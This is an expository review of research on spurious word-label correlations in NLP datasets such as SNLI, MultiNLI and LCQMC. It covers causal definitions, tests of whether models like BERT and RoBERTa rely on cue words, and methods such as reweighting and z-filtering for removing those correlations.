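*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical research centre that trains a classifier to find diagnoses in doctors' notes from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how often they see the disease and in how they format their notes, so the formatting predicts the diagnosis. The hospital is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate although neither affects the other. An invariant classifier would give the same diagnosis if a different hospital had written up the same patient. A classifier that relies on formatting might not, and its accuracy would drop at new hospitals.

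The toy grammar shows that being uninformative and being invariant are separate properties. When α is 0.6, "pizza" predicts the label even though the label doesn't depend on it, and when negation is perfectly balanced, "not" doesn't predict the label even though the label does depend on it. Eisenstein therefore treats a word-label correlation as necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation in the causal sense. A high z-statistic makes a word a candidate, and someone who knows the task has to decide whether changing the word should change the label.

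A z-statistic of zero also doesn't show that a word has no effect on the label. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that statistical independence puts no limit on how much a label may depend on something. In the simplest case, half the texts with a word are positive, and so are half the texts without it. The word may never affect the label, or adding or removing it may always reverse the label, with the two directions equally common, as with "not" in the balanced grammar. The counts are the same in both cases, so more data would not distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires changing the word in actual examples and labeling them again.

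Several things can make a word correlate with a label it doesn't affect. The label may have influenced the words, as when SNLI's workers had to write a contradiction and chose "sleeping". A confounder, like the hospital, may have influenced both. Or the correlation may come from selection, as in Gardner and colleagues' model of people who reject some examples.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, created artificial cues of all three kinds in three text datasets. For each combination of cue and dataset, they made two training sets in which the cue differed in strength, and a test set in which its link to the label was reversed. They used a training method that penalises a model for relying on patterns whose link to the label differs between the training sets. It beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by between 7 and 58 percentage points.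 The origin of a correlation seems to matter less than whether it varies between the training sets. That is a problem for negation in NLI. Negations go with contradictions in both SNLI and MultiNLI, whose creators used similar protocols, so comparing the two would probably not show that the cue is unstable.

### Words that are necessary but not sufficient

"Not" often affects the label, so it would be wrong to demand that a model ignore it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate words like this from irrelevant ones. They use two quantities from the study of causes:

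- The probability of necessity (PN) applies to examples that have both the word and the label. It is the probability that the label would change if a different word took the word's place.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) applies to examples that have neither the word nor the label. It is the probability that putting the word in would produce the label.

The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are both averages over the contexts in which a word might appear. In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", replacing Spielberg's name with another director's would leave the review positive, and adding his name to a bad review would not improve it. His name therefore has a PN and a PS of about zero, which makes it irrelevant to the label.

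For "not", they use the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Replacing "not" with "also" removes the contradiction, so "not" is necessary here. It is not sufficient for a contradiction in general. If a premise describes a man playing a guitar, the hypothesis that he is playing for money is neutral, and so is the hypothesis that he is not playing for money.

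To estimate PN, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the feature in 20 randomly chosen examples, then labelled the edited examples themselves. They got 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and 0 for a pair of exclamation marks added as an artificial cue. With so few examples, the estimate for negation could easily be off by 0.2, but the gap between negation and punctuation is too large to be due to sampling error.

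The result also depends on which replacements are allowed. Replacing "not" with a random word usually changes the relation between the sentences, so "not" is necessary under this kind of edit, and the tested model's prediction should change with the label. Ravuru and Srivastava instead have a language model remove a cue by rewriting the example so that the relation, and therefore the label, stays the same. The tested model's prediction should then stay the same too.

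Joshi and colleagues define a word's spuriousness as 1 − PS, and call the word spurious if this is above zero. They admit that the definition may be too strict, since context can alter the effect of almost any word, which would make every word spurious. This is close to the competency claim, but they conclude instead that even an ideal model has to use "not", and that the mistake is to use it while ignoring the words around it.

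PS can also give odd results. In Eisenstein's grammar, every positive sentence without a negation is like "was delicious", and adding "not" always makes it negative. "Not" therefore has a PS of 1 and a spuriousness of zero, even when the grammar is balanced and "not" doesn't help predict the label. Real sentences are less regular, but the example shows that PS can't be calculated from the share of a word's examples that have the label.

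The distinction affects both testing and debiasing. To check whether a model ignores directors' names, a researcher can swap them and see whether its predictions stay the same. Replacing "not" ought to change the predictions, so the researcher has to keep it and vary the rest of the sentence. If the model then fails, the cause may be the new material rather than "not". In Joshi and colleagues' debiasing experiments, erasing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation hurt its accuracy, while erasing an irrelevant one made little difference.

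Removing a model's reliance on an irrelevant word can make it less accurate on ordinary text. Grunenwald and colleagues used film reviews with actors' names inserted, pairing Morgan Freeman with positive reviews and Adam Sandler with negative ones. After ordinary training, accuracy was 57.4% on reviews where the name pointed to the wrong label. A strong penalty for unstable patterns raised that to 67.1% but lowered accuracy on the unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. The model may already have associated the names with sentiment from pretraining, in which case the penalty could have suppressed some useful information along with the names, but the experiment doesn't establish that this caused the drop.

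### Too little balancing and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept the premise that context can change the effect of any word. They argue that if this makes single words spurious, it does the same to combinations of words. Their example is a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
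| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model could fit these data by learning what the words mean or by memorising the four two-word phrases. A model that memorised them would misread "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good", and it could only guess at "good". Balancing single words therefore doesn't force a model to learn how words combine. The example is tiny, though, and shows only that memorising is possible. With many thousands of varied phrases, learning how words combine might be easier than memorising every phrase.

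Balancing pairs of words as well would leave nothing to learn in this example, because "very good" and the other three phrases would each have to be negative as often as positive. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with the XOR function, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input predicts the output alone, but the two together determine it, so balancing the pairs removes all the information. For the same reason, if the longest text in a dataset has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words leaves no signal.

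They leave open whether a useful level of balancing exists in between. In theory, one does. For example, if the output is 1 whenever an odd number of three inputs are 1, no single input or pair predicts it, but all three together do. It is much less clear whether a dataset of natural sentences could have this property, or whether an automatic filter would find it.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also point to datasets whose creators filtered out easy examples. On HellaSWAG, a test of common sense, the first models scored 47%, and larger ones soon reached 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky take this as a sign that stronger models find subtler correlations. They may be right, but the scores would also have risen if the models had become better at the task.

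Their other objection is that some correlations are worth learning. Speakers leave out most of the context, so a listener needs default assumptions. When they wrote, the default answer to "who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden, though the answer would differ for a question about 2019 or the television series *The West Wing*. Similarly, people are usually happy to receive a gift, even if some gifts disappoint. A model couldn't learn such regularities from a dataset that balanced them all out.

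This is a good argument for keeping the link between "amazing" and positive labels, since the word usually expresses praise, but not for keeping the link between "cat" and contradiction in SNLI, which reflects nothing about cats. A model might also keep its defaults from pretraining even if its fine-tuning data were balanced, so balancing one dataset may do less harm than the argument suggests.

Relying on a word's default meaning can also mislead a model. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a sentiment model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The writer could be pleased or disappointed, but the model labelled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence. Three methods for tracing its decision all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer a model that declines to answer in such cases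 or asks for more information. They also suggest adding more negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor to training data, and relying less on large training sets for single tasks.

They make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between professions and gender, which they think models should not use as defaults. They also accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can help models generalise.

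### Choosing which words to debias

All four papers agree that a model shouldn't choose a label from one word while ignoring its context. None expects realistic data to be free of single-word correlations, and they differ over which ones to remove. The table applies each paper's reasoning to three words, assuming each strongly predicts a label in the training data.

| Paper | Main target | "Pizza" in reviews | "Not" in NLI | "Amazing" in reviews |
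|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues | Every word that predicts the label | Debias | Debias | Debias to test understanding, keep to sort reviews |
| Eisenstein | Words that predict the label but don't affect it | Debias | Needs a further reason | Keep |
| Joshi and colleagues | Irrelevant words, with necessary ones handled separately | Make the model ignore it | Keep it and add harder contexts | Keep if it is nearly sufficient |
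| Schwartz and Stanovsky | Social stereotypes above all | Depends on whether it is a useful default | Keep it and add more negation | Keep |

The hardest case is "not", although the correlation between negation and labels in NLI was one of the findings that started this research. Many people feel that "delicious" carries sentiment and "not" just reverses it, so a model should link only "delicious" to the label. Eisenstein points out that neither word counts nor counterfactual invariance supports this intuition, because both words affect the label and either can be balanced. He suggests that the intuition might be justified by considering many tasks at once and preferring models in which each word directly informs only a few labels.

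Researchers disagree partly because they have different aims. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers and found that only 4% used a causal definition of "spurious". More often, researchers objected to a correlation because it would not hold in new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), could cause harm (28%) or was not something a person would use (18%). Some papers gave several reasons.

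These reasons can conflict. Abusive posts often mention minority groups because those groups are frequent targets, so the correlation between the groups' names and the "abusive" label is real and stable. A filter that relies on it will still flag harmless posts by or about the same people. Someone concerned about harm would debias the names, while someone concerned only with whether the correlation holds in new data might leave them alone.

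A single word can also have both kinds of link to a label. "Nobody" goes with contradiction in SNLI partly because negating a caption can really contradict it, and partly because of the workers' writing habits. The 99.5% share doesn't show how much each contributed. Balancing the data so that only a third of the examples with "nobody" are contradictions removes both effects. To remove only the effect of the habits, a researcher would need to know how often "nobody" goes with contradiction in sentence pairs that weren't written to order.

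## How can one tell that a trained model relies on these words?

Ordinary test accuracy can't show whether a model relies on biased words, because the test set has the same word-label correlations as the training data. In LCQMC, 26% of the test examples contain at least one word that Du and colleagues count as biased in the training data, so relying on these words could raise a model's accuracy on those examples.

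### Giving the model one word at a time

The most direct test is to give the model only the word. Gardner and colleagues did this with ALBERT fine-tuned on SNLI and RoBERTa fine-tuned on RTE, an older and much smaller NLI dataset. For each word, they made one input with the word as the whole premise and an empty hypothesis, and another with the two swapped. They then averaged the probability that the model gave to a particular label across the two inputs.

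To choose the words, they assigned each word that occurred at least 20 times to the label for which it had the highest z-statistic. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics to the 50 with the lowest. A model that ignored the correlations should give both groups about the same average probability.

On SNLI, the high-z words raised the probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On RTE, the increase for entailment was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues think this is because RTE has about a hundredth as much data. That's plausible, but they also used a different model for RTE, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

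Many of the high-z words, such as "for" and "near", are only slightly skewed. The result therefore suggests that models learn weak correlations in common words as well as strong ones in words like "nobody". However, a few strong cues could account for much of an average over 50 words.

The main weakness of this test is that its inputs look nothing like real examples. Gardner and colleagues chose them because replacing a high-z word with a low-z word in a real sentence would usually produce nonsense, and they acknowledge that a model may treat the word differently in context. The test measures a model's default response to a word. A model could favour contradiction when given only "nobody" and still correctly label "Nobody is in the pool" as following from "The pool is empty".

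### Watching which examples the model learns first

If a word makes the label easy to guess, a model should learn the examples containing that word quickly. Du and colleagues tested this on LCQMC with the pretrained models BERT, ERNIE and RoBERTa. They split the training set into 98,260 biased examples, which contain at least one biased word, and about 140,000 unbiased ones. They fine-tuned each model on the data in three orders (biased examples first, biased examples last, and random) and tracked the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

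When the biased examples came first, the loss fell faster than in random order, rose slightly when the unbiased examples began, and then fell again. When the biased examples came last, the loss fell more slowly than in random order until the unbiased examples ended, and then more quickly. All three models showed this pattern.

The biased examples are evidently easier to learn, but the curves don't show why. Many biased words are rare, and a rare word can make a pair of questions easy for a legitimate reason. If it appears in only one question, for example, that is decent evidence that the questions don't match. Showing that the model relies on the word-label correlation requires a closer look at individual predictions.

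### Tracing predictions back to words

Attribution methods score each word in an input by how much it contributed to the model's prediction. Du and colleagues used one called LIME, which makes many copies of the input with random words removed and records the model's prediction for each copy. It then fits a linear formula that estimates the model's prediction based on which words are present. A word's weight in the formula is its score.

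Biased words ranked among the four most influential words about 80% of the time in LCQMC's test set and the adversarial set, and 68% of the time in the questions from the phone maker's dialogue app. Question pairs average about 11 words in LCQMC's test set and 9.5 in the other two sets, so a word picked at random would make the top four roughly 36% to 42% of the time. Du and colleagues also found that biased words ranked in the top four much more often than random words that were not stop words.

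A high rank shows that a word mattered, but not that it pushed the prediction towards the label it usually appears with. For each label, Du and colleagues therefore also divided the number of examples to which the model gave that label by the number that really have it. A ratio above 1 means that the model predicts the label too often. They compared the ratio for all examples with a biased word to the ratio for only those in which LIME ranked the biased word first.

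In the adversarial set, the models favoured the word's usual label more strongly when the biased word ranked first. The ratio was about 7% higher for words that usually go with "no match" and 6% higher for those that usually go with "match". In the dialogue-app questions, it was 26% higher for "match" words, although this figure comes from only about 160 examples per model. In LCQMC's own test set, "no match" words had the expected effect, but "match" words had almost none.

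The one clear exception was "no match" words in the dialogue-app questions, for which the ratio was slightly lower when the biased word ranked first. Du and colleagues attribute this to models' tendency to predict a match when two questions share many words, which can outweigh the effect of the biased word. To check, they kept only pairs with a small edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one question into the other). Among pairs at most one edit apart, the ratio was 0.086 higher on average when the biased word ranked first. The difference shrank to 0.022 when they included pairs up to five edits apart.

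This supports their explanation, but nearly all the ratios in that check are below 1. For BERT, the ratio rose from 0.74 to 0.83 among the closest pairs. BERT predicted "no match" too rarely in both groups, and the biased words brought its total closer to the correct number. The check is therefore evidence that the words influence predictions, but not that they cause errors.

*Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021) concludes that models rely too much on words that have high local mutual information (LMI) with a label, including negations, numbers and function words. The paper ranks words by their LMI with each label and checks how often the most influential word in a training example comes from the top 5% of the ranking. It measures influence with integrated gradients, an attribution method based on how sensitive the output is to each word as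 the input changes gradually from a blank text to the real one. However, LMI favours common words, which also have more chances to be the most influential word in an example, so some of this overlap could arise by chance.

The choice of attribution method also affects the results. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested several methods on models that they knew relied on particular tokens. They took three datasets and added examples in which made-up tokens determined the label. Models trained on these data correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new examples containing the tokens, while models trained on the original data correctly labelled 50%. The first group of models must have relied on the tokens, so a good attribution method should have ranked them first.

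Some of the most popular versions of these methods did poorly even with simple shortcuts. Small technical choices, such as whether to use the model's final probabilities or the raw scores behind them, could change the result. In one sentence from a film review, one method ranked "eastwood" as the most important word, another ranked it in the middle, and two, including LIME, ranked it last. Du and colleagues used only LIME, so their 80% might have been quite different with another method. Their comparison with random words is more reliable than the 80% figure, since a general flaw in LIME should affect both groups of words.

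### Comparing accuracy where the word helps and where it misleads

Serrano and colleagues look at where a model makes its mistakes instead of using attribution. They divide the test examples that contain a biased word into usual-label examples, which have the label that usually goes with the word, and unusual-label examples, which have any other label. For "nobody" in SNLI, the usual label is contradiction. A model that relies on the word should be more accurate on the usual-label examples.

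To find out whether a difference in accuracy could be due to chance, they use a permutation test. It keeps the number of correct predictions fixed and asks how often a random shuffle of the correct and incorrect predictions would put at least as many correct ones among the usual-label examples. The number of possible arrangements is finite, so the probability has an exact formula:

p = Σ C(U, k) × C(N, c − k) / C(U + N, c)

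Here U and N are the numbers of usual-label and unusual-label examples, c is the total number of correct predictions, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The sum runs over every k from the observed number of correct usual-label predictions to the largest possible number.

Suppose there are 8 usual-label and 4 unusual-label examples, and the model gets 9 right, including all 8 usual-label ones. There are C(12, 9) = 220 ways to distribute 9 correct predictions among 12 examples. Only C(8, 8) × C(4, 1) = 4 of them include all 8 usual-label examples, so p is 4/220, or about 0.018. If the model had instead got 7 usual-label and 2 unusual-label examples right, p would be about 0.24, because 52 of the 220 ways include at least 7 usual-label examples.

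Most words appear too rarely in a test set to give a clear answer on their own, and testing each one separately would bring back the problem of multiple tests. Serrano and colleagues therefore pool the examples for the 50 words with the highest z-statistics for each label and run a single test. An example can fall into both the usual and the unusual group. Entailment is an unusual label for "sleeping" and a usual one for "outdoors", so an entailment example containing both words counts once in each group.

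They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large three times each on SNLI, QNLI and QQP (question pairs from Quora). They also trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on each dataset without pretraining. The table gives the p-values for ordinary training.

| Dataset | RoBERTa-large (three runs) | LSTM without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.9 × 10⁻³⁵, 1.1 × 10⁻²³, 2.2 × 10⁻²³ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸³ |
| QQP | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁶, 2.6 × 10⁻²⁰, 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | About 10⁻⁶³⁸ |
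| QNLI | 0.0057, 0.024, 0.053 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶¹ |

Chance can't explain the results for SNLI and QQP, and strong evidence of bias remained even after Serrano and colleagues reweighted the training data. For RoBERTa on QNLI, the evidence is mixed. QNLI has the weakest word-label correlations of the three datasets, which may partly explain this, but the LSTM trained on it shows clear bias. Pretraining may have given RoBERTa better ways to solve the task. The LSTM may also have made more mistakes, which would give the test more data.

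A p-value, like a z-statistic, measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the bias. In the small example above, accuracy was 100% on usual-label examples and 25% on unusual-label ones, and p was 0.018. With 8,000 usual-label examples at 92% accuracy and 4,000 unusual-label examples at 90%, p would be about 0.0001, although the gap is only two points. The p-values in the table therefore can't show whether one model is more biased than another, so it would help to see each model's two accuracies alongside them.

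Unusual-label examples may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the word. Serrano and colleagues give the example of "favorite", which goes with the neutral label in SNLI because a photo caption rarely reveals what someone likes best. An example that pairs "favorite" with entailment or contradiction is therefore odd, and its label may be less reliable. Even an unbiased model might make more mistakes on such examples. One could check this by comparing how often human annotators agree on examples with usual and unusual labels.

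### Finding the words automatically

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, use the model itself to find important words, whereas the tests so far start with a list of suspicious words from the training data. They run a BERT sentiment classifier on a set of reviews and record its attention scores, which determine how much each word feeds into the representation used for the prediction. They then average the scores for each word and lower the scores of rare words to rank the words that seem most important to the model.

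Many of these words express sentiment, so the next step is to run the same model on reviews of something else and look for words whose importance drops. "Good" should matter for both films and restaurants, while "Spielberg" should matter only for films. The resulting list still includes words like "delicious", which express sentiment only about some subjects. To remove them, Wang and colleagues replace each remaining word with synonyms and keep it on the list only if the model's accuracy changes. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

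After each step, crowd workers judged whether the flagged words determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table shows the percentage of the top 50 words that the workers considered spurious.

| Reviews | Attention only | After comparing datasets | After replacing synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (films) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp (restaurants) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon (kitchen products) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

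The later steps help, but about two thirds of the final list for films were still false alarms. The crowd workers also judged only the words, so they could confirm that a brand name like "Cuisinart" doesn't express sentiment, but not that the model relied on it.

A dataset of biographies provides a better check. The task is to tell surgeons from other physicians, and the dataset's creators made gender a strong cue by removing most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons. Six of the method's ten highest-ranked words were gendered, such as "she" and "his", and its top 50 included 9 of the 12 gendered words on a list drawn up in advance.

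The evidence that the model uses a word comes from attention scores and the synonym test, and both have problems. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention may not accurately reflect how a model works, although integrated gradients gave similar precision. The synonym test can produce unnatural text. "Keep loaf I made fresh" is not good English, so the odd wording might have changed the prediction. Another of their replacements, "ipod" for "iPhone", isn't a synonym.

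The evidence is clearer when researchers insert the cue themselves. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, put one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones, in about 0.3% of the training data, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the result. They then changed only the name in the test reviews. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% with the name from the negative training reviews, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the name from the positive ones.

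They also traced the effect inside the model. They ran the model on the same review with a planted name and with a neutral one, copied the internal values of individual components from one run to the other, and measured how the output changed. Most of the direct effect came from a few attention heads in the last layers. Attention heads are components that move information between words. Copying the values along the pathway through these heads from the planted-name run into the neutral-name run lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 11 points, while planting the name itself lowered it by 19.5 points. The pathway therefore accounts for over half of the effect.

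This is strong evidence because changing an actor's name does not change the correct label. The same test would not work for "not" in NLI, where replacing the word often changes the label.

### Rewriting examples without the cue

Ravuru and Srivastava avoid this problem by rewriting whole examples to remove the cue while keeping the label. For MultiNLI, the discovery stage of their UNMASK pipeline reduced 625 proposals to ten patterns. Six link negations or words such as "always" and "never" to contradiction, three link word overlap to entailment, and one links long hypotheses to the neutral label.

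A screening step then uses examples that have the pattern but not its usual label. If the model relies on the pattern, it should predict the usual label more often for these examples than for examples without the pattern. This is better than counting errors, as the permutation test does, because noisy examples might cause any kind of error, while reliance on the pattern should make the model wrongly predict the usual label. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.

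For the causal test, Ravuru and Srivastava have GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove the pattern. Code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, classifies the relation between the rewritten sentences without being shown the intended label. Ravuru and Srivastava then measure how the tested model's probability for the pattern's usual label changes. They count a pattern as verified if this probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is significant at the 1% level.

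| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | Examples | Average drop (points) | Verified in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | 15.0 | Both |
| Over half of the shorter sentence's words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | 188 | 13.2 | Both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.1 | 141 | 11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | 11.1 | Both |
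| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | 152 | 8.6 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | 7.9 | Both |
| "All" or similar in one sentence, "none" or similar in the other | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "always" or "never" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | 75 | 6.7 | BERT |
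| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | 7.4 | Neither |

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, consistently across all three training runs. The largest drops came from word overlap rather than particular words, which fits Du and colleagues' finding that overlap can outweigh a biased word.

A strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava emphasise that the pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test in both models, but this is weak evidence for the general point. The pattern's average drop was 7.4 points, almost the same as for negation in the hypothesis, which passed, but its test had 27 examples while the negation test had 421. It's better to treat the pattern as unresolved. They also describe RoBERTa as immune to the three patterns that affected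 only BERT, but those tests used between 47 and 78 examples, so RoBERTa might still rely slightly on those patterns.

The size of the drops is also uncertain. When an example has several patterns, the rewriting removes them together, so each drop is an upper limit on the effect of one pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava encountered this problem when they applied the method to online comments labelled for toxicity. Removing interjections along with other patterns lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 points, but removing interjections alone had no statistically significant effect.

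Some rewrites may also change the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI rewrites and found that 5 did not clearly preserve the label, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If a tenth of the rewrites changed the label and the model's predictions changed accordingly, that alone could lower the average probability by almost 10 points, which is more than the measured drop for negation. The reviewer considered all five borderline, so the true effect is probably much smaller, but this possibility makes drops of seven or eight points harder to interpret.

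Accuracy on the original examples suggests that negation misleads the models. BERT correctly classified about 85% of MultiNLI's same-genre development set, but only 62% of the neutral examples with a negation. Sampling error could easily shift the 62% by several points, since there are only 87 such examples, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested BERT on two sets of film reviews, where the patterns were mostly groups of sentiment words such as "superb" and "stupid". None of the 13 patterns they could test was verified, and the average change was less than one point. They expected this, since sentiment words are part of what the task measures. The result makes it less likely that rewriting by itself causes large drops. But the rewritten reviews still expressed the same opinion, often over many sentences, so the model had other evidence for the right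 label. As with "not", a test of whether the model relies too much on "superb" would have to keep the word and change the text around it.

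## How are biased and unbiased examples separated by counting words?

The simplest method is to list the biased words and mark every training example that contains one as biased, whatever the example's own label is. Du and colleagues do this for question matching with their 80% rule, which counts a word as biased if it appears in at least three training examples and at least 80% of those examples have the same label. All other examples count as unbiased, which means only that none of their words met both conditions.

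### How much data the 80% rule marks

The share of biased examples varies enormously between the datasets that Du and colleagues examined.

| Dataset | Task | Labels | Biased examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChnSentiCorp | Sentiment of Chinese reviews | 2 | 95.11% |
| LCQMC | Question matching | 2 | 41.15% |
| SNLI | NLI | 3 | 4.84% |
| MultiNLI | NLI | 3 | 0.25% |

Du and colleagues state their thresholds only for question matching, even in the appendix. If they required more occurrences or a higher share for SNLI, for example, that alone would lower its figure. The comparison across datasets is therefore rough, but text length and dataset size would produce large differences even with identical thresholds.

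Longer texts are more likely to be marked as biased, because one biased word is enough to mark an example. LCQMC's question pairs have about 11 words. If each word had the same independent chance of being biased, that chance would have to be 4.7% for 41% of the pairs to be marked. At the same rate, a 63-word review would have a 95% chance of being marked. Length alone could therefore explain most of the gap between LCQMC and ChnSentiCorp.

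Length can't explain the SNLI result, because SNLI's pairs are longer than LCQMC's. *FinNLI* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025), which introduces an NLI dataset about company finances, gives SNLI's average lengths as 14.1 words for premises and 8.3 for hypotheses. At LCQMC's rate, about two thirds of SNLI would be biased.

Dataset size is a likely reason for the difference. SNLI has more than twice as many examples as LCQMC and about half as many distinct words, so an average word occurs roughly 440 times in SNLI and 45 times in LCQMC. Rare words often reach 80% by luck, and common ones almost never do. The number of labels matters too. The table shows how often a word unrelated to the label would pass if the labels were equally common.

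| Occurrences | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 11% |
| 5 | 38% | 14% |
| 10 | 11% | 1% |
| 20 | 1% | Under 0.01% |

(The chance rises between three and five occurrences because two out of three is only 67%, while four out of five is enough.)

SNLI and MultiNLI also have some protection because each premise comes with one hypothesis per label, so a rare word in a premise normally stays far below 80%. ChnSentiCorp lacks this protection and is a small dataset of long texts with two labels.

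A dataset with a low share can still have many cues. The 80% rule leaves about 95% of SNLI unmarked, yet a classifier given only the hypotheses got 67% of the test set right. Most of its success must come from words with weaker skews or from combinations of words. MultiNLI has weaker word-label correlations than SNLI, and Serrano and colleagues found that its average skew was the smallest of their four datasets. But hypothesis-only classifiers still beat guessing on it by almost 20 points, so 0.25% is a poor guide to how much of it is free of cues.

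### Weighting examples instead of deleting them

Deleting every biased example from LCQMC's training set would remove two fifths of the data and, by definition, every occurrence of the 15,866 biased words. A model fine-tuned on the rest would have to rely on what it learned about those words in pretraining.

Du and colleagues propose a graded alternative called Less-Learn-Shortcut. It scores how biased each biased example is and converts the score into a weight, with lower weights for more biased examples. The weight multiplies the example's loss during training:

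total loss = Σ weight(example) × loss(example)

An example with a loss of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5 adds 0.4 to the total loss and changes the model half as much as it would with a weight of 1, which is ordinary training. A weight of 0 has the same effect as deleting the example. Weighting can therefore reduce an example's influence less for a word with an 81% share than for a word with a 99% share.

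Lowering an example's weight makes sense when the word predicts the correct label, but less so for the 13 SNLI examples that contain "nobody" and are not labeled contradiction. Those examples train a model not to rely on the word, so ideally they should get more weight.

Serrano and colleagues looked for example weights that would give each label an equal share of every word's total weight, for all words with at least 100 occurrences. For "nobody", the 13 examples not labeled contradiction would together need twice the weight of the 2,368 that are. If "nobody" were the only word to balance, each of the 13 would have to count as much as 364 contradictions, and a model would see the same 13 examples again and again.

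No weighting can balance a word that never occurs with one of the labels. For this reason, Serrano and colleagues had to leave out "recess" in SNLI and "gobi" and "weakest" in QQP. Each example also has only one weight, so changing it to balance one word affects every other word in the example. After weighting, the average gap between a word's label shares and equal shares fell from 0.057 to 0.040 in SNLI, but rose from an already small 0.022 to 0.084 in MultiNLI.

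### z-filtering step by step

The filter that Wu and colleagues developed, called z-filtering, takes the example's own label into account. It builds a new dataset gradually and uses z-statistics, with an expected share of one third, to decide which examples to admit:

1. Start with an empty filtered set and divide the original data into batches.
2. Calculate the z-statistic of every feature for every label, using only the examples already in the filtered set.
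3. For each label, list the k features with the highest z-statistics. Wu and colleagues set k to 20.
4. Go through the next batch. Reject an example if it has a feature on the list for its own label, and otherwise add it to the filtered set.
5. Return to step 2 until no batches remain.

The filter admits the whole first batch, because an empty set has no biased features. After that, the filter partly corrects itself. If "nobody" is on the list for contradiction, the filter rejects contradictions containing "nobody" but still admits entailment and neutral examples containing it. The word's z-statistic for contradiction falls until other features overtake it, and then contradictions containing "nobody" can be admitted again.

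The features range from single words to the label predicted by a BERT model that sees only the hypothesis. Wu and colleagues treat a word in the premise and the same word in the hypothesis as two features, because the premises are balanced across labels and combining the counts could mask a skew in the hypotheses.

The procedure can also start from an existing dataset instead of an empty set. It then adds a new example only if the example lacks the features most biased towards its label in that dataset. Wu and colleagues used this method to add about 593,000 machine-generated pairs to SNLI while keeping all the original pairs.

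### Both rules on six examples

Six invented hypotheses show how the rules differ. The fifth follows from a premise such as "The station is empty." To keep the arithmetic short, only single words count as features, each batch has two examples, k is 1, and a word needs a positive z-statistic to get on a list.

| | Hypothesis | Label | 80% rule | z-filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody sings | Contradiction | Biased | Kept |
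| 2 | Nobody swims | Contradiction | Biased | Kept |
| 3 | Nobody eats | Contradiction | Biased | Rejected |
| 4 | Nobody reads | Contradiction | Biased | Rejected |
| 5 | Nobody waits | Entailment | Biased | Kept |
| 6 | People run | Neutral | Unbiased | Kept |

"Nobody" occurs five times, four of them in contradictions. That is exactly 80%, so "nobody" is a biased word and all five examples containing it are biased, including the entailment. The other words occur once each, too rarely to qualify.

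Z-filtering starts with an empty set and adds examples 1 and 2. "Nobody" now occurs twice in the set, both times in contradictions, so its z for that label is 2.0. "Sings" and "swims" occur once each and have a z of 1.4. The list for contradiction has room for one word, so it holds "nobody", which has the highest z. The filter then rejects examples 3 and 4, which are contradictions containing "nobody". Example 5 also contains "nobody", but the filter adds it because its label is entailment and the list for entailment is empty. The filter also adds example 6.

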